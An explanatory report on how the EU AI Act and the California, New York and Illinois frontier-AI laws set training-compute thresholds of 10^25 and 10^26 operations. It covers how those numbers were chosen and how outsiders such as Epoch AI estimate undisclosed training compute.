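# How AI laws set compute thresholds when training figures are secret

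## What is a training-compute threshold, and which laws use one?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set by law. If a developer uses more than that to train an AI model, the law treats the model as potentially among the most dangerous and puts extra duties on the developer, such as safety testing or publishing a plan for handling severe risks. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher.

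The company that trains a model can count those operations, but hardly anyone else can, because leading developers rarely publish the figure or the details needed to work it out. The trade journalist Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls compute "easy to count and hard to fake" and says this is why legislators favour it. That is fair from the company's point of view, but legislators have had to choose the threshold, and will have to revise it, from estimates, forecasts and whatever companies decide to disclose.

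### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for fractions and decimals. A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), measures how far off the model's predictions are, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Each round takes many additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total across all rounds. The American state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so arithmetic on whole numbers counts too.

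FLOP is a count of operations performed, like the distance on a car's odometer. It is easily confused with FLOPS, with a capital S, which is a speed in operations per second. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a modern AI chip. At that speed, they would reach 10^25 operations in a little under 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of peak speed, so they would take about a month and about nine and a half months. The same machines can therefore produce a model above or below either threshold, depending on how long the developer runs them.

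Even specialists confuse total operations with operations per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, expands FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second". By that definition, 10^26 would describe the speed of a computer with a hundred billion of the chips just mentioned. The error doesn't affect the paper's comparison of the laws, but a reader who used the definition to answer a compliance question would get a meaningless result.

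Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the first large run, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and software rewards the better attempts. The three state laws add together the compute from both stages, and the EU's text refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, but neither wording fully settles what counts toward the total.

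For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, there is a standard approximation for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from adding the operations in two steps. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Working out how to change each parameter then takes about twice as many, or four more. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as comparing tokens with one another in long texts. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only those active parameters.

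Meta published enough about one large model to try this out. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 family, the company gave Llama 3.1 405B 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The sum is then

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which agrees with the total Meta itself reported for pre-training. Llama 3.1 405B is an old model by now and useful here only because its inputs are public. It came out at nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of California's. A model of the same size would pass 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens and would need about 41 trillion to pass 10^26.

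A second way to calculate the total starts from the hardware. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the European Commission's research centre, describes both methods, calling them parameter-based and hardware-based. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran, and the fraction of peak speed they achieved. A developer has the inputs for both methods and can use one to check the other. An outsider without the token count or the chip-hours has to guess at least one factor, and if that guess is off by a factor of two, so is the total. An error of that size hardly matters for a model far above the threshold, but it can change whether a model near the threshold appears to exceed it.

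### The laws

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and sets stricter rules for those it calls models with systemic risk. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and repeats the 10^25 presumption. Rijo reports that the guidelines also use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose.

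California was the first American state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois was third, with a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

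**Compute thresholds in law, December 2026**

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Revenue test | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk. Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluation, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents | None | 2 August 2025 |
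| California: SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Every developer above the line: a transparency report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days. Large developers also: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Over $500 million a year for the "large" tier | 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement with the state | Over $500 million a year for the "large" tier | 1 January 2027 |
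| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Over $500 million a year for the "large" tier | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The EU kept its threshold at 10^25 when it amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed several of the Act's other duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows this figure in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the day the package took effect. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces each amendment, and none alters Article 51. The Commission also kept its power to change the threshold by delegated act, a measure that amends certain details of an EU law without a full new law.

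California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in nearly the same words. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California statute, defines it as a "foundation model" (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition. New York's original bill had a second condition, a training run costing more than $100 million in compute. The final version dropped it and adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

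In these laws, revenue, unlike compute, determines only how many duties a developer has. The $500 million test counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of the developer's affiliates. A start-up with little income that trains a model above 10^26 still has to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it is exempt from the safety framework requirement and, in Illinois, the audit. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the two tiers are one way of doing that.

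More importantly, the threshold has a different legal effect in the EU than in the three states. In the EU, it creates a rebuttable presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the stricter class. The developer may argue that it does not, and the Commission may put a model below the threshold into that class because of its capabilities or impact. In the three states, the threshold defines which models are frontier models. California, for example, counts a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations as a frontier model but not one trained with 9 × 10^25, regardless of how capable either is. An error in the count therefore matters more in the states, where no official has the power to correct for it by examining the model.

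The thresholds also cover very different numbers of models. Rijo notes that by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. In 2026, "only a handful" were above 10^26, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts may add to the list, and CSIS says they have much in common with the three enacted laws. As of late October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) named only California, New York and Illinois as states that had enacted such laws. The federal executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release.

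### Who knows the figure

Whether secrecy about training compute is a problem depends on who needs the figure and what for. Developers, regulators and the public have very different levels of access to it.

The developer knows the most about how much computing power a model's training will use, and knows it early. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the explanatory text to the AI Act, gives the EU's reasoning that training takes considerable planning and the developer allocates computing resources in advance. This is why the two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before a model has crossed the threshold, as soon as the developer knows that it will. California and New York also rely on this foresight, defining a frontier developer to include anyone who has started a training run and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26.

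Regulators vary widely in what they can learn in confidence, and the EU's is in the best position. The European Commission's *Article 52* summarises the duty to notify. The wording of that duty, given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, requires the notice to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Prighter's *Annex XI*, a reprint of the list of required contents, includes the training time and the computing resources used in training, such as the number of floating-point operations. The Commission can therefore get the figure, or something close to it, without the public seeing it.

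California's statute has no equivalent. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, from large developers, regular summaries of risks from models in internal use, but those provisions don't require a developer to report a compute figure. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement that lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not training compute. Both states let the responsible agency ask for more in that statement, and New York's office may also consider further reporting requirements by regulation. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will see a company's unredacted documents, but their job is to check whether a large frontier developer has met its duties, so a company that considers itself below 10^26 will not have hired an auditor.

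The public and most legislators get the least information. A California transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to state the training total, and developers may redact trade secrets. A reader can infer that a large developer probably places the model above 10^26, but not how far above. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the EU provision that requires a public list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, but neither list includes training totals.

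Applying the law to one model mostly requires the developer's own count of training compute. The developer must first decide whether the law applies, and a regulator that doubts the answer needs to see the figure privately. Publishing the figure would add little to this process, but it would matter a great deal in a state whose regulator has no routine way to get it.

A legislator choosing between a threshold of 10^25 and 10^26 operations wants to know how many models fall on each side, how many will in three years, and how capable the models just below the threshold are. No single developer can answer these questions. A regulator's confidential files would help, but developers notify regulators only about models that meet the existing test, so the files contain the least information about models below the threshold, which matter most to a legislator considering lowering it. Some of the relevant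 models also don't exist yet. Legislators therefore rely mostly on public estimates and forecasts, and errors in these affect the threshold they set.

Researchers, journalists and rival companies can check whether a model crosses a threshold only if the evidence is already public or the definition rests on something outsiders can observe. California's legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The 10^26 threshold meets that criterion poorly as long as developers keep their compute totals secret. When the department invited comments ahead of its first report, due by 1 January 2027, it told contributors not to include confidential or proprietary information, so a company that regards its training figures as a trade secret could not have supplied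 them that way.

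## How were 10^25 and 10^26 chosen?

Lawmakers settled on these numbers between the autumn of 2023 and the summer of 2024. The best-known frontier model at the time was GPT-4. OpenAI had declined to say how much computation it used to train the model, but outside researchers estimated about 2 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is half that estimate, and the American threshold of 10^26 is five times the estimate. The legal texts contain almost no reasoning for either number, so the best evidence comes from officials' remarks to reporters, the sponsor of California's first bill, and researchers who had argued for thresholds.

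### GPT-4's missing figure

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) covers the model's capabilities, limitations and safety, but leaves out its size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such large models. It also said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how much to disclose, so it was not ruling out showing the figures to someone in confidence.

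Epoch AI estimated the undisclosed figure from indirect evidence. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reported the estimate as a fifth of 10^26, or 2 × 10^25. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, mentioned the same figure without indicating that it was an estimate.

### An example in a research paper

The number 10^26 was in circulation before any government used it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Leung and colleagues, July 2023) argued that governments should regulate the most capable models. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, calls *Frontier AI Regulation* the main existing paper proposing such regulation.

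In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues asked how a regulator could tell in advance which models might be dangerous. They knew of no rigorous method and made no definite recommendation. They wrote that one simple option was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. Later they used the same number as the upper limit for a blanket exemption, so that small and academic developers could be certain the rules did not apply to them.

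They did not derive the number, but two of their remarks suggest why they chose one of about that size. They said no existing model appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which suggests a threshold above the compute used to train GPT-4. In a footnote, they put the cost of a 10^26 run at nearly $100 million or more, which few developers could afford. They based that cost, too, on public estimates of how much computation a dollar buys, some of them from Epoch.

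The appendix also listed two weaknesses. The first was that as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, so models below a fixed threshold become more likely to be dangerous. The paper suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as new models do better on standard tests, much as some sums of money set in law rise with inflation. The second weakness was that someone could take an openly released model below the threshold and train it further until it was above.

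GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, gave the White House science office similar advice that year. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* recommended regulating the next generation of models, those trained with substantially more compute than any earlier model. The White House adopted the same approach, though there is no public proof that it took its number from either text.

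### The US executive order: 10^26

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report to the government, and to update the definition regularly (Federal Register, 2023). As a stopgap until the Secretary issued a definition, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Companies with models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The section that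 sets these numbers gives no reason for any of them.

The little explanation available comes from press briefings. CIO Dive reported that a senior administration official told reporters the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and looked ahead to the next generation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a briefing, similarly told Henshall that current models would fall below the threshold and the next state-of-the-art models would probably exceed it. Scharre added that experts did not know how to define a sufficiently dangerous model, the task the order had given the Commerce Department.

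Neither account names the estimate behind the claim that no model on the market exceeded 10^26. The official who made the claim needed some idea of GPT-4's total training compute. OpenAI may have supplied a figure privately, but the public one was Epoch's estimate. The official hedged the claim with "My understanding is", but it was fairly safe, because GPT-4 would have crossed the threshold only if Epoch's estimate was too low by a factor of five.

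The claim about the next generation also needed a forecast. Epoch had found that the compute used to train AI models was doubling every six months. At that rate, a developer starting from GPT-4's estimated total would pass 10^26 after about 14 months.

The administration's reasons for caring about compute are better documented. Ben Buchanan, a former White House special adviser on AI, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that two events of 2020 convinced him and several future colleagues that compute mattered. One was a paper on scaling laws, the regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance. The other was OpenAI's GPT-3, which showed that large investments in training paid off. The same conviction lay behind the administration's export controls on advanced chips, and it explains the choice of compute as the measure, though not the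 choice of 10^26.

President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls the order the first real-world example of a compute threshold.

### The EU: 10^25

The EU's negotiators chose the lower threshold, 10^25, as they finished the AI Act in the last months of 2023. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Neither article shows how the negotiators got from that definition to 10^25.

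The definition does show which models they wanted to catch. A law aimed at models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones has to cover some that already exist. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, read it this way. They sorted the options a regulator had in 2024 into three bands:

- **10^26 to 10^27:** models beyond any yet built, which the US order aimed at.
- **10^25 to 10^26:** the leading models of the day, which the EU added.
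- **10^24 to 10^25:** models behind the leaders, which only a very cautious regulator would include.

On their account, a regulator should choose 10^25 if it has concluded that models like GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra need oversight, and 10^26 if it believes that no current model has worrying capabilities.

The evidence that those models were above 10^25 was thin. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler found only one model available in the EU with an officially reported total above the threshold, Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection AI. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more. The text of the Act doesn't include the figures the negotiators used, but the EU's choice was more exposed to error than the American one. If GPT-4's real total was less than half of Epoch's estimate, the best-known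 model was below a threshold meant for the most advanced models. The Commission's power to add models below the threshold offered some protection against such a mistake.

There was also a risk of catching too many models. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimated the cost of training a model at each threshold. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the rules would cover. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of peak speed. Each chip then performs about 2.9 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million. Clark multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave about $10 million for 10^25 and $104 million for 10^26.

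He wrote that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected when it drafted the law. His example was the French company Mistral, whose Mistral Large model he thought was probably above 10^25. He said this was a guess, and although he was a senior figure at a rival developer, he did not know the actual figure.

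### California's SB 1047: 10^26 and $100 million

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have imposed much heavier duties than the later SB 53. For example, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before they began training it.

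The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied these duties to a "covered model", defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That computation also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training started, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Fine-tuning a covered model created a new one if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute figures by regulation, while the dollar amounts stayed in the statute and rose with inflation.

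The bill's findings mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and the need to keep computing power accessible to start-ups and academic researchers, but they do not explain why the threshold is 10^26. Wiener gave a reason in remarks reported in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story. He argued that developers had already tested the models then available for highly hazardous capabilities, and that a threshold of 10^26 was a clear way to exclude models that the evidence showed could not cause critical harm. Like the executive order, the bill was aimed at the next generation of models. His argument depended on the tested models being below 10^26, and the public evidence that GPT-4 was below it was again an estimate.

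The $100 million condition could have changed which models the bill covered, even though it was close to the compute threshold at 2024 prices. By Clark's figures, a 10^26 run on H100s cost $69 million if nothing went wrong, so it would have been exempt. The same run on the older A100 chips cost $119 million. Prices were also falling. Heim and Koessler cite research that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years on the chips used for machine learning. At that rate, $100 million would have paid for about 2 × 10^26 operations by late 2026, and the cost condition would have exempted every model between 10^26 and that level. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but models that cost less than $100 million to train would still have been exempt.

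California's next attempt, SB 53, dropped the cost condition but kept 10^26. In September 2024, Belfield described the number as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny", but its origins hardly justify that status. It was an example in a paper in July 2023 and a stopgap in an executive order that October, and none of these texts derives it from a particular level of danger.

### Why count compute at all?

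A compute threshold can still be justified even if the case for a particular number is weak. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for having a threshold, but they concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, which is what regulators care about, because the two are connected by three imperfect links. More training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, the measure of error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to come with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk.

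The link between loss and capabilities can be especially uneven. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of the models OpenAI built while developing GPT-3, where the smaller models scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Capabilities also depend on improvements made after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

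They propose using the threshold only as an initial filter, to pick out the few models worth examining. Crossing it should trigger fairly light duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, and the test results should then decide which safeguards the developer needs. EU law already treats large websites this way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates, even though user numbers don't measure harm. The Institute for Law & AI's article also describes the threshold as a filter, and adds that courts could use training compute even where no threshold exists, for example as a sign that a developer should have foreseen some harm.

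Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research arm, rejected this reasoning in a July 2024 paper. KSL quotes her as finding "no clear scientific support" for using such measures as a proxy for risk, and calling current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler agree that the proxy is crude and that a threshold can become outdated, but disagree with her about how much that matters. If the threshold only determines which models are examined, a harmless model above it leads to some unnecessary testing. A dangerous model below it is a more serious problem for their argument, because it would not be examined. They accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and rely on other laws to address part of that risk.

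They list six useful properties of training compute. Most of them hold even if the developer never publishes a figure.

| Property | Heim and Koessler's argument | Figures it depends on (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Compute correlates with loss, capabilities and so risk | Totals for many models from different developers |
| Easy to measure | Follows from the model's design or from hardware records | The developer's own |
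| Known in advance | Developers plan expensive runs carefully, so they can estimate the total before training | The developer's own |
| Hard to circumvent | With the same methods, less compute means a less capable model | The developer's own, plus outside records to catch a false count |
| Externally verifiable | A cloud provider can confirm usage without seeing the model's design or data | The provider's records, which can stay confidential |
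| Tracks cost | Ten times the compute costs about ten times as much, so the threshold spares small developers | The developer's own total and public chip prices |

Outsiders can verify a developer's training compute without publishing the figure. This works best when the developer rents its computers, because a company that trains models in its own data centres has no independent provider to confirm the count.

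To measure how training compute correlates with risk, researchers need compute totals for many models and evidence of what each can do. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the right threshold is highly uncertain. A threshold that is too low burdens harmless models, while one that is too high misses dangerous ones. Public compute figures would have helped with this choice, but in 2023 OpenAI had just withheld the most important one.

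Lawmakers also had no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to the Institute for Law & AI's article, which adds that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by AI models), so an outside estimate could differ from the legal total even if both were accurate. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning added so little. It usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. At those proportions, fine-tuning could not have moved GPT-4 across either threshold, because adding 14% to Epoch's estimate gives about 2.3 × 10^25.

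## How do outsiders estimate compute that developers do not publish?

The figure of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 is based on second-hand reports about which chips OpenAI used and for how long. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, gives GPT-4 as an example of the least certain kind of estimate, which is based almost entirely on plausible ranges for quantities the developer never published.

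When a developer reports a model's total training compute, the group's researchers record it. Otherwise they prefer to count the operations from the model's size and training data. If they can't do that, they multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. If they also know too little about the hardware, they work backwards from the model's cost or test scores. Each fallback needs less information from the developer and usually gives a less certain estimate.

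### Counting operations from the design

The counting method multiplies six operations by the number of parameters, the number of tokens in the training data, and the number of times the developer ran through that data. If a paper describes a model's design in full, Epoch AI can instead add up the operations layer by layer.

Its worked example is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Processing one token took that model about 3.1 × 10^8 operations. Tripling this to include the learning step gives 9.3 × 10^8. The paper reported 300,000 training steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. The total is therefore about 7 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold. The estimate needed few assumptions because the paper gave the model's design and the length of training.

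Few developers of leading models still publish both the parameter count and the amount of training data. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, most of the entries calculated from these figures are for models whose developers described them openly, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

Even a published parameter count can mislead if the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Training took 2.4 × 10^26 operations if every token passed through all the parameters, but 3 × 10^25 if each token used an eighth of them. Outsiders who don't know what share each token used can't tell whether the model exceeds California's threshold.

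### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method needs four inputs: the chip-time (the number of chips multiplied by how long they ran), the type of chip, the number format, and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed the chips achieved. Developers sometimes publish one or two of these. For an image model called ImageGPT, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on Nvidia's V100 chips but no number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, because a large company was training the model in 2020, and 30% utilisation. It then multiplied:

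2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The number format matters because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Jack Clark's 2024 estimates of the cost of reaching each threshold imply the 8-bit rate, and they would double at the 16-bit rate. The effect can be larger on other hardware. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, said they had trained it for a week on a single V100 but did not give the number format or say whether they had used the chip's specialised circuits. According to Epoch AI, those omissions alone could change the compute total by a factor of four.

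Utilisation falls short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. *Estimation* gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs. An earlier guide, *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but noted that the best value was uncertain.

A hypothetical training run shows how much these inputs matter. Suppose satellite photographs and press reports suggest that a developer trained a model on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total is

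50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

If the chips ran for 50 days at 30% utilization, the total is about 6.5 × 10^25 operations. Neither set of assumptions is unusual, but the model would count as a frontier model under the American state laws with only one of them.

**Training compute of 50,000 chips under different assumptions**

| Utilisation | 50 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
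| 30% | 6.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 8.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 |

In this example, the length of the training run matters slightly more than utilisation, and outsiders often know it only roughly. A company may announce a model's release date, but training could have ended weeks or months earlier. The table also treats the number of chips as certain, which it rarely is. All six totals are far above the EU's threshold, so the same uncertainty would not affect the model's status there.

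### Working back from cost and test scores

If a developer reveals roughly what it spent on training, outsiders can divide that amount by the rental price of a chip to get chip-hours, then apply the hardware method. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, the French model that Clark had guessed was above 10^25. It used the known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider, to estimate 1.1 × 10^25, which is 10% above the EU's threshold. If Mistral had paid 15% more per chip-hour than Epoch AI assumed, the estimate would have been below the threshold.

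Cost figures are often vague too. In March 2025, after the writer Ethan Mollick published an article on new models, Anthropic told him that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to the correction reproduced in Willison (2025). Epoch AI used comments of that kind to estimate the training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The cost alone therefore left a ninefold range, which ran almost exactly from the EU's threshold to California's. Anthropic's direct statement about 10^26 was more useful for the legal question than the dollar figure.

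The other fallback is to estimate compute from test scores. Models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. For each available benchmark, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve relating scores to compute, using models whose training compute they know. They then use the curve to estimate the compute of the model they are investigating from its score. Their final figure is the median of these estimates.

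Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known totals and estimating those totals from the models' scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The method wrongly put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and a Llama 3 model above the EU's threshold. Qwen took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and the Llama model took 6.3 × 10^24 but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. The largest model in the test took 3.8 × 10^25, so the test gives no direct evidence of how well the method works around 10^26.

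The method also assumes that a model gets about as much performance from each operation as the models used to draw the curve. As training methods improve, newer models reach the same score with less compute, so the curve overestimates their compute. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores. It also excluded "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because the extra computation they do while answering a question raises their scores without adding to their training compute.

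The case for regulating by compute depends on compute being a reasonable guide to capability. Compute estimates derived from test scores can't help establish this, because they assume the relationship. Epoch AI tells analysts to exclude such estimates from any study comparing compute with benchmark performance, such as a check of whether models above 10^26 are more capable than those below.

### How uncertain are the results?

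Each entry in the database has one of three confidence grades. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, each grade has represented a 90% confidence interval since June 2024, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The table applies each grade to a model with an estimated total of 2 × 10^26, twice the American threshold.

**Confidence grades and the 10^26 threshold**

| Grade | Error either way | Range around 2 × 10^26 | Estimate needed for the whole range to be above 10^26 |
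|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 times | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | about 31 times | 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^27 | about 3 × 10^27 |

An estimate of twice the threshold doesn't settle whether the model is above it, even with Epoch AI's best grade, "Confident". With the worst grade, "Speculative", the range extends below the EU's threshold as well. Epoch AI grades an estimate "Confident" when the developer reports all the details or omits only something fairly predictable, such as utilisation. An ambiguity like MedBERT's lowers the grade to "Likely". A "Speculative" estimate may depend on leaks, or on statements Epoch AI describes as consistent with a wide range of values, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

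Each grade applies to whichever of three quantities is least certain: the compute, the parameter count or the size of the dataset. A model with a fairly good compute estimate can therefore get a poor grade because nobody knows how much data the developer used. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 uses different labels. It marks GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 as "low-precision", the middle label, although *Estimation* gives that figure as an example of a speculative one. Taken literally, a 31-fold error in either direction would put GPT-4's compute anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, a range that includes both thresholds.

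Some estimates also depend on other estimates. Inflection AI said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Forty percent of the GPT-4 estimate is 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 and so had probably taken at least as much compute as Inflection-2's reported total. This judgment is sensible, but it determines which side of the threshold the estimate is on.

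### Post-training

Outsiders could ignore post-training when it used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), that changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to get much more out of reinforcement learning by training models to reason through problems before answering. The article cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, which is why Epoch AI expected the growth to slow.

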